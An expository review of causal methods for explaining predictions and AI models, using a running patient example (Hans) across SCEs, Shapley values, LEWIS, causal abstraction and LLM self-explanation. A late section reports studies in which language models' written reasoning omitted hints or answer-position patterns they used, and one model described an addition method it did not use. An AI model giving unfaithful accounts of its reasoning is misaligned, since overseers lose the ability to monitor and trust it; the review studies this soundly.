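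They also need some causal knowledge, though less than a full SCM. Users supply a partial order of the inputs and state whether inputs of equal rank influence each other or share a hidden cause. A mistake can change the scores a great deal. For example, if we reverse the arrow between age and food habits, the score for Hans's diet changes from −1.8 to between +2.7 and +4.0, depending on how closely age and diet are related.

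The asymmetric version is especially sensitive to the assumed causal order, and even an arrow of zero strength can change the explanation. Heskes and colleagues consider a predictor whose output is 1 if exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no inputs is "yes". For a prediction of 1, each input gets a score of a quarter. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second gives the second a half and the first nothing.

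### LEWIS: the chance that a change would flip the decision

LEWIS, which Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, named after David Lewis, explains decisions with two outcomes, such as approving or rejecting a loan. Let $o$ be the good outcome and $o'$ the bad one, $x$ a higher value of some variable and $x'$ a lower one, and $k$ what else we know about the person. The two main scores are

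$$\text{necessity} = P(o'_{X \leftarrow x'} \mid x, o, k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P(o_{X \leftarrow x} \mid x', o', k)$$

The necessity score is the probability that somebody with a good outcome would have had a bad one if $X$ had been lower. The sufficiency score is the probability that somebody with a bad outcome would have had a good one if $X$ had been higher. In a loan example, an applicant called Maeve has a sufficiency score of 28 per cent for the purpose of her loan, which means the bank would have approved her with that probability if she had wanted to buy furniture.

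These counterfactuals are on Pearl's third rung. Carloni and colleagues warn that in explainable AI, "counterfactual explanation" often means instead the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction. Suppose the predictor classifies people as healthy if their predicted score is at least 60, and Hans's is 56.3. If only his age changed, he would have to be 19 years younger to reach 60. But in the causal model, a younger Hans would also eat worse, and his predicted score would fall to 54.4.

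The full equations give a definite counterfactual outcome for each change. Raising Hans's food score to 90 gives a prediction of 65.3, so the probability that this change makes him healthy (its sufficiency) is 1. Lowering his age to the average gives 52.4, so the sufficiency of that change is 0.

Galhotra and colleagues assume that the user knows the causal graph but not the equations, so they estimate the scores from groups of similar people. Imagine that, among old patients, the predictor classifies 50 per cent of those who eat well as healthy and 20 per cent of those who eat badly. If age is the only common cause of diet and health, and eating better never turns a good prediction into a bad one, then

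$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{0.5 - 0.2}{0.8} = 37.5\%, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{0.5 - 0.2}{0.5} = 60\%$$

Of the badly fed patients with a bad prediction, 37.5 per cent would get a good one if they had better food. Of the well-fed patients with a good prediction, 60 per cent would get a bad one if they had worse food.

The assumption that increasing an input never worsens the outcome excludes cases such as a medicine that helps some patients and harms others. Without it, data give only upper and lower bounds on the scores. In a simulation where the assumption failed for up to a quarter of the relevant cases, the estimates of Galhotra and colleagues stayed within 5 per cent of the true scores.

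LEWIS can also score variables that the predictor never receives. Galhotra and colleagues cite an online shop that set prices by customers' distance from competitors' stores. Income was not an input, but poorer customers tended to live further away and paid more. Marginal Shapley values can't show this link between income and price because they score only the inputs.

### Ten networks and one patient

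Zečević and colleagues tested CXPlain on the question about Hans's mobility. They trained ten explanation networks on resampled data and obtained positive scores for all three variables, with age highest, food habits second and health lowest. They object that the scores don't distinguish health, the direct cause, from the two indirect ones, and don't show that age lowers mobility while good food raises it.

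Both objections are correct about what CXPlain reports. But the ranking is puzzling, because mobility depends directly only on health in the true graph. A predictor that had learned this would not use age or food habits, so hiding them would change nothing and health would get the entire score. Either the predictor relied on age and diet as stand-ins for health, or the explanation networks estimated the scores badly. In the first case, CXPlain would have correctly exposed a flaw in the predictor, which is the purpose of an attribution method.

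This test also did not need the explanation networks. Hans's mobility was in the data, and Schwab and Karlen note that anyone who has the true outcomes can use the error differences directly. Those differences would have shown which of the two explanations is right.

Zečević and colleagues raise two more complaints after looking at other patients. The ranking of age and nutrition changes between similar patients, and for one patient neither matters. They call this inconsistent because the same causal mechanisms produced all the records. But the same mechanisms can affect people differently, as the different contributions for Hans and Kurt showed, and a score for one person should reflect that. They also object that patients with identical records always get identical scores, even if their noise terms differ. This is also true of SCEs, which are computed from the same records.

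### A hundred patients with low mobility

Rödling and colleagues compared the temporal version of the SCE method with LEWIS and causal Shapley values. They call this a "very asymmetric comparison", since no other method produces structural explanations over time. They reduced every variable to "above average" or "below average", added the previous year's values as inputs, and trained classifiers to predict whether mobility would be above average. They explained the predictions for 100 patients with low predicted mobility.

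For several patients, LEWIS gave sufficiency scores near zero for every variable. A score of zero can be correct even if the variable influenced the patient's mobility. Since 60 per cent of mobility carries over from the previous year, improving one other variable may not be enough to lift a patient above the average.

Rödling and colleagues may also have computed the scores in an unhelpful direction. They write that they started from the *alternative* category of each variable and calculated the effect of changing it to the patient's current one. Taken literally, the score for a patient in poor health is the probability that going from good health to poor health would turn a prediction of low mobility into one of high mobility. That probability would be close to zero for any sensible predictor. Galhotra and colleagues measure how much poor health contributes to a bad outcome by calculating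 the effect of changing the current value to a better one.

Rödling and colleagues add that users can find out only by trial and error whether a category has a positive or negative effect. LEWIS helps somewhat, because it infers the order of the categories from the predictor's output when that order is unknown, and it reports positive and negative contributions separately.

The causal Shapley values gave the most weight to last year's mobility, and more weight to last year's health than to this year's. Rödling and colleagues suggest that the many indirect effects reduced the score of this year's health. A method based on total effects should produce this ranking, given the simulation equations. One point of health this year adds 0.2 points to this year's mobility. One point of health last year adds 0.24, half through this year's health and half through last year's mobility.

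The temporal SCE also applies "mostly" to last year's mobility, so the two methods agree on the most important factor. The SCE program received the complete graph, while the Shapley method received only a partial order that put age and nutrition on the same level and left out the effect of one on the other.

That difference limits all of these tests. An SCE is correct if the program reads the graph correctly, so comparing SCEs with the graph almost guarantees a perfect result. The attribution methods describe a trained classifier, which may not have learned the graph. A fairer test would be to train a predictor with a known fault, such as reliance on an irrelevant variable, and check which explanations reveal it. SCEs would fail that test because they never use the predictor.

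### Different answers to different questions

| Method | Question | Result for Hans's health |
|---|---|---|
| SCE | Which direct causes favoured the outcome, and which worked against it? | Because of his age, although he eats well |
| CXPlain | Which inputs made the prediction more accurate? | His age did; his food habits made it less accurate |
| Causal Shapley values | How much does setting each input move the prediction? | Age −1.9, food habits −1.8 |
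| LEWIS | How likely is a given change to flip the decision? | Certain for a food score of 90, impossible for average age |

An attribution method that uses causal knowledge can still give a nonzero score to an input that does not cause the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which $X$ causes $M$ and $M$ causes $Y$. A predictor estimates $M$ as the average of $X$ and $Y$, so it uses an effect of $M$ as evidence. When $X$ and $Y$ are both 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The causal version of Shapley values assigns 0.375 of this to $X$ and 0.125 to $Y$, although $Y$ has no influence on $M$.

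If a program predicts health partly from mobility, a method that scores its inputs would attribute Hans's low predicted health partly to his poor mobility. This correctly describes the predictor, but a doctor who took poor mobility as a cause of his poor health might try to improve his health by giving him a walking frame. An SCE based on the right graph would not list mobility as a cause of health, but it also wouldn't reveal that the predictor uses mobility.

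Some newer methods learn the graph instead of requiring the user to supply it. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) does this for LEWIS and applies it to credit ratings. *Causal SHAP* (2025) runs the PC algorithm, then weights each input's score by the strength of its causal connections. Learning the graph makes both methods easier to use but exposes them to the errors of graph learners. PC cannot determine the direction of the arrow between Hans's age and diet, and whether his diet gets a positive or a negative score depends on that direction.

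A more useful development for SCEs is to score arrows instead of inputs. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes an earlier method of this type, Shapley Flow, which adds up the contributions of all paths through an arrow. Any cut that separates the sources of the graph from the prediction then has the same total. Hans's predicted health has three such contributions:

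- −7.7 from his age directly;
- +11.6 from his age through the better diet expected of older people;
- −7.6 from eating worse than expected at his age.

Cutting the graph just before the prediction combines the last two on the arrow from food habits. This gives the marginal values, −7.7 for food habits and +4.0 for age. Cutting it at the sources combines the first two and gives the asymmetric values, +3.9 for age and −7.6 for the rest of his diet. Both results describe the same flow at different points, so they don't conflict, although they appeared to in the earlier table.

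There is still no agreement on which variables along a causal chain should get credit. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) points out that causal Shapley values can give credit to a variable further down the graph because some orderings set that variable before its cause. Its benchmark therefore evaluates methods' scores for the earliest causes separately from their scores for all variables.

Assigning an amount to each arrow would fit SCEs well, because an SCE already includes a judgment about each arrow. For a linear SCM, these amounts are the contributions used in the sign rule.

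SCEs could also use CXPlain's resampling to express uncertainty. A program would run the graph learner on many resamples of the patient records and count how often each clause appears in the resulting explanations. If "because of his high age" appeared in 55 of 100, a doctor would know to treat that clause with caution. Resampling would not reveal an error that every run repeats, such as a missing common cause.

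## Explaining a neural network instead of the world

Suppose a clinic uses a neural network to choose patients for an exercise programme. The network reads one scanned page from each patient's file and rejects anyone whose health seems too poor. It rejects Hans. With a correct causal model of patients, the SCE program can explain why Hans's health is poor: he is old, although he eats well. But it can't explain why the network rejected him. The network may have relied on a note about how badly Hans walks, a symptom of his poor health, or on a stamp that the geriatric ward puts on all its files.

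Two such networks could differ in what they use, one only the note and the other only the stamp. If all the patients from the geriatric ward walk badly and nobody else does, both networks make the same decision about every patient. The patients, the data and the causal model of health are also the same, so no explanation computed from these alone can be right about both networks. But if we erase the stamp from Hans's page and run the networks again, only the one that uses the note will still reject him.

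*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates a prediction from the attribute being predicted. The network's input always causes the prediction but rarely causes the attribute. For example, Hans's page causes the network to predict poor health, but it doesn't make him ill. A causal answer to "Why did the network reject Hans?" therefore needs a causal model that includes the network.

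### Six questions and one true model

The 2026 paper "Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise" argues that research on explanations is divided because it neglects the causal models that could settle its disputes. The paper reduces the field to six questions.

| About | Questions |
|---|---|
| The data | What explains their distribution? What factors generate them? |
| The predictive model | How does it turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? |
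| One decision | Why did the model make it? Why would it have differed for another input? |

According to the paper's main theorem, anyone with full access to the true SCM can answer all six questions accurately and completely. The theorem assumes that the SCM has well-defined noise terms, no cycles and no unmeasured common causes. The proof relies on the fact that an SCM determines all three rungs of Pearl's ladder: the distribution of the data, the effect of every intervention and the answer to every counterfactual.

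The theorem is less informative than it sounds, because the paper defines an "accurate and complete" answer as one that agrees with the true SCM. *Position* denies that this makes the theorem a tautology and compares the true SCM to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible classifier for a given problem. Nobody can normally build that classifier, but its accuracy is an upper limit for real ones. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't help measure how far a particular explanation is from the limit.

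The theorem covers a network's own computation only if someone has added that computation to the SCM. The theorem's wording refers to the SCM of "the data-generating process", which for Hans would naturally be the model of age, food habits, health and mobility. That model can't distinguish the two networks that reject him. In the proof, however, the SCM also contains the network's inputs, hidden layers and outputs. Elsewhere, the paper assigns questions about the data to the world's SCM and questions about internal mechanisms to the network's SCM.

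A companion theorem states that any SCM other than the true one answers at least one of the six questions incorrectly. It assumes that any two different SCMs answer at least one of them differently, which is almost the conclusion. The theorem also covers all six questions together, while a user may have only one question. The doctor who overestimated the effects of both age and diet had the wrong SCM but still explained Hans's bad health correctly. *Position* similarly concedes that correlations may be enough to detect a pattern or a bias, and that an approximate causal model can be valuable where reliability matters.

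### Exact equations, meaningless variables

The variables of a neural network's SCM are its inputs, neurons and outputs. In one respect, a network is much easier to model than a group of patients, because anyone who has its weights knows every equation exactly and the direction of every arrow. They can also set any internal value and rerun the same input as often as they like, and there are no hidden common causes.

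But an SCE computed from it would be useless. A small network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and one output has about two million arrows, and the answer to "Why is Hans's score low?" would start with up to 1,000 clauses such as "because neuron 412 is high". Each clause could be true without telling the doctor whether the network used the stamp. In the causal model of patients, by contrast, anyone can understand the variables, but the equations may be wrong.

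Causal abstraction is an attempt to combine exact equations with readable variables. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks in a series of papers from 2020 onwards. Researchers write down a small causal model that they understand and propose which part of the network plays the role of each of the model's variables. They then test the proposal by swapping internal values between two runs of the network.

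A post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that correctly adds three numbers. Suppose researchers think the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum in a particular neuron, and then adds the third. To test this, they run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the neuron's value. Then they run it on 1, 3 and 5, but replace the neuron's value with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, this changes the stored sum from 4 to 9, so the network should output 9 + 5 = 14.

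Other hypotheses about the neuron predict different outputs for the same swap:

| What the neuron holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| The third number | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 |
| The sum of all three | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

One swap is weak evidence, so researchers repeat it with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the small model's prediction. A network can get every ordinary sum right and still score low on this measure, which means that it doesn't work in the hypothesised way.

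For the clinic's network, the small model might contain a variable for "the page has a stamp". Researchers would record the internal state that supposedly represents the stamp on Hans's page and insert it while the network reads an unstamped page. If the network then rejects that patient too, the state probably carries the information about the stamp. Once the whole small model has passed such tests, it is an SCM of the network, with variables people can understand, and a program could use it to answer why-questions. This extends causal answers to models that never learned a causal graph, although someone still has to supply the hypothesis.

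There are too many possible matches between variables and groups of neurons to test them all, so Geiger and colleagues use methods such as attribution scores to find promising candidates. They can also train a network to have the structure they want. In the addition example, they would train it to output 9 for the ordinary input and 14 after the swap.

### When too many explanations fit

Networks rarely store a readable quantity in a single neuron, so researchers often apply an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's values into a new set of variables. They swap the value of one new variable and convert the result back. Most studies use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to be linear.

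*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a limit on these maps, almost any network matches any algorithm for the task perfectly. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different internal states and that the internal states can lead to every possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then perform the algorithm's computation itself. It can recover the three input numbers from the internal state and add the first two. When mapping back to the network, it can return an internal state that makes the network output 14.

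They confirmed this on a language task called indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence like "After Anna and Ben had lunch, Ben gave the bill to" with "Anna". Flexible maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The maps also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained model tested, which can't do the task.

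Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result, but there is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. But they found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so the simplicity of a map may itself be evidence. At the least, researchers can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If they find an equally good match there, the original match isn't evidence of what the network has learned.

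Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, raise a different problem, that several algorithms can match the same network. This can happen even without an alignment map. Suppose each of the three hidden neurons in the addition network copies one input, and the output neuron adds all three. Swapping the first two neurons together gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as if the network added the first two numbers first. Swapping the last two gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, as if it added the last two first. Both hypotheses pass every such test, though the network adds all three numbers in one step.

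Both small models correctly predict what happens after the swaps they describe, so an engineer can rely on either for that purpose. But it would be a mistake to report that because the network adds the first two numbers first, it doesn't add the last two first. Explanations of Hans's health also varied with the reference group, and two of them could be right at once.

### Causal models over concepts

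The small model needs variables that people care about, which are often not the network's inputs. A scanned page consists of pixels, and nobody asks whether Hans was rejected because of pixel 5,012. Bjøru and colleagues combine three components to bridge this gap:

- the network to be explained;
- a causal model over concepts, such as age, mobility and the stamp;
- a mapping that turns a set of concept values, plus everything else that varies between pages, into an input for the network.

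To explain a decision, the program changes a concept in the causal model, lets the change affect other concepts, generates the corresponding input and runs the network on it. The program scores each change by its probability of sufficiency, the same kind of quantity LEWIS calculates. LEWIS requires inputs that are already meaningful, such as income, but this method also works for images. Bjøru and colleagues demonstrate it on classifiers trained on photographs of faces.

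The framework doesn't require fully known equations, but without them the answer may be a range. In the example used for LEWIS, the sufficiency of better food was 37.5 per cent, assuming that better food never worsens a prediction. Without that assumption, the same data are consistent with anything from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent. Knowledge about some of the equations can narrow the range.

Because changing one concept can change others, these scores can mix facts about patients with facts about the network. If a younger Hans would walk better, changing his age can reverse the rejection even though the network never uses his age. The explanation also depends on the list of concepts. If the list omits the stamp, the stamp counts as part of "everything else", and no explanation will mention it. Bjøru and colleagues therefore stress that people must interpret an explanation in the context in which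 the program generated it.

### A causal graph of a language model's decisions

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (June 2026), Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues try to get the concepts from the model itself. Their four-step method builds a graph that runs from a text through concepts to a language model's classification of that text.

The language model first classifies a set of texts, and its answers replace the correct labels. It then proposes concepts that distinguish the classes and lists which classes each concept supports in each text. In a medical example, a headache may support both migraine and sinusitis but not influenza.

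Next, the model rewrites the texts to produce combinations of concepts missing from the original data. It might change "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" to "I feel a strong headache since this morning", which removes the sensitivity to light. The program keeps a rewritten text only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. Each original text goes through 11 successive rounds of these changes. Finally, a graph learner that allows cycles estimates the causal graph from the expanded data.

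Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied the method to three language models and three tasks: diagnosing a disease from a description, judging whether a film review is positive, and choosing the better of two answers to a question. Because the true graph is not known, they checked how well a simple regression could predict the model's classification from its parents in the graph, and how well it could do so from sets of concepts that lacked at least one parent. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions from the parents, followed by the average for the other sets.

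| | Disease | Film review | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 67 / 61 | 80 / 77 | 79 / 74 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67 / 59 | 84 / 78 | 83 / 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 / 56 | 80 / 75 | 64 / 62 |
| Chance | 33 | 50 | 50 |

The parents did better in all nine cases, but the differences are small, and an average of many sets, some of them poor, is easy to beat. The parents also met a stricter standard by ranking among the three best sets in 50 to 100 per cent of the test runs, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. Even so, they failed to predict about a third of the diagnoses, so the graph or the regression is missing something that influences the model.

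The test also can't confirm the direction of arrows between concepts, since causes and effects predict each other equally well. This is not a problem for the final classification, because the method allows no arrows out of it.

A more basic concern is that the language model proposes the concepts, assigns their values and judges the rewritten texts. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that these self-assessments may be unfaithful and that errors can spread. If a model relied on something like the stamp but listed only symptoms, the graph would leave the stamp out. Comparing the graphs of several models is still informative. For the synthetic medical texts, the three models produced similar concepts but different arrows, while for the film reviews even the concepts differed.

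The SCE program couldn't use these graphs directly because they may contain cycles and because a value such as "supports migraine and sinusitis" can't be classed as above or below a mean.

### Language models' explanations of themselves

Asking a language model for its reasons is much easier. Zečević and colleagues regard the resulting answers as unfaithful rationalisations of the process that generated the data, and present CAT as an alternative. But an answer can also be unfaithful to how the language model reached its decision. Suppose a language model rejects Hans because of the stamp and then writes that he is in poor health because of his age. This correctly explains Hans's health but not the rejection. CAT would produce much the same sentence from the model of patients, and it would be equally wrong about the decision.

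So CAT can improve on a language model when the question is about Hans and the SCM is right. Zečević and colleagues claim that CAT also has the advantage of being robust to randomness in the noise terms. The rules use only signs, so noise changes a verdict only when it pushes a value across its mean. A language model that samples its words can give different reasons each time. None of the experiments in their abstract compares CAT with a language model. A fair comparison would also give the language model the graph, the coefficients and Hans's data, and with these it might well write the same sentence as CAT.

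Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a related distinction for language models that explain people's decisions. Predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it and explaining it are separate achievements that need separate evidence. A system could do the first two without any information about what caused the choice. Before crediting a model with an explanation, Wang wants researchers to specify what it is supposed to explain, choose a test suited to that claim, show that a system that only predicts choices and gives plausible reasons would fail the test, and limit their conclusion to what they tested.

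By the same reasoning, the user study on CAT can show that its explanations are plausible, but not that they are true.

### Written reasoning and what drives the answer

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these steps alone don't explain the answer. The paper calls a chain faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. The steps must affect the answer and include every critical cause of it. A faithful chain should also be logically sound, but the paper applies this condition less strictly because a model can reason badly.

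They collect several kinds of evidence that chains often fail these conditions. In one experiment, researchers arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models tended to choose that position, their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and they never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning. In another, researchers put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time when it used it, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

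In a third example, looking inside Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that it added 36 and 59 by combining a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

These models are all at least a year and a half old. The rates also depend on the test. Another study found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which was not specially trained to reason. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

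One survey used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025, to find out how much researchers rely on models' chains of thought. In 217 of them, a central method or safety argument would fail if the chains were unfaithful. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35) and autonomous systems (14 of 37).

On hard problems, a model may need to write out the steps to reach the answer. If so, the steps are part of the computation, and Barez and colleagues accept that this makes the chain more likely to be faithful. They also accept that even an incomplete chain can help people monitor a model, because it may reveal a harmful intention. Still, they want researchers to test chains before treating them as explanations.

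To test whether a model's answer depends on a step in its explanation, one can delete or change the step and see whether the answer changes. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) uses SCMs and counterfactuals to audit language-model agents this way. But if the answer doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret. In one case, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12. It could presumably reach the answer another way, such as by recalling a memorised fact.

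The deleted step may have produced the original answer, with the memorised fact producing it only after the deletion, just as Suzy's throw broke the bottle even though Billy's rock would have broken it otherwise. To find out, researchers would have to block the route through the memorised fact inside the network and delete the step again.

### What another prompt would have produced

Counterfactual tests of language models raise a further problem, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model rejects Hans in 40 per cent of runs when his page has the stamp and in 30 per cent when it doesn't. In the run that counted, the page had the stamp and the model rejected him. Would it have accepted him without the stamp?

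An SCM in Pearl's sense puts all randomness into noise terms, so we would have to keep the noise from Hans's run and change only the page. The two rejection rates, 40 per cent with the stamp and 30 per cent without it, don't determine how likely he would then have been to be accepted. If the stamp never turns a rejection into an acceptance, the 30 runs in 100 that reject the unstamped page are among the 40 that reject the stamped one. Only 10 of those 40 would then have ended in acceptance without the stamp, or 25 per cent. But if the 30 rejections all come from the other 60 runs, Hans would certainly have been accepted.

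Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, avoids this ambiguity by treating the random choice of each word as truly random. The choice then has no hidden noise value that we could carry over to another prompt. If the actual prompt $x$ produced the output $y$, the probability that a different prompt $x^*$ would have produced $y^*$ is

$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

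We just run the model on the new prompt. Without the stamp, Hans would have had a 70 per cent chance of acceptance. Anyone who can use the model can estimate this chance, whereas the rival methods need access to how it samples words.

Those methods also favour counterfactual outputs close to the actual one, and here they would give the 25 per cent. Beckers considers this useful for some purposes, such as comparing models, but unhelpful for explaining an output, where the aim is to find small changes to the prompt that change the output a lot. He also argues that the random numbers a computer uses, which may depend on the time of day, are not part of what people mean by the model.

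Removing the stamp raises Hans's chance of acceptance by only ten points, from 60 per cent when the stamped page is rerun to 70 per cent. The second figure alone doesn't measure the stamp's effect, since the formula would still give Hans a 60 per cent chance if we removed a comma that had no influence. An explanation therefore has to compare the distributions for the original and edited pages.

Beckers proposes using such counterfactuals to test what language models report about themselves. We can ask the model how it would have decided without the stamp, then run it on the unstamped page and compare its decision with its answer. He cites earlier work in which language models did rather poorly at this under deterministic settings. With random outputs, the test needs many runs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 40 and 30 per cent, we would have to run each version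 of Hans's page about 350 times.
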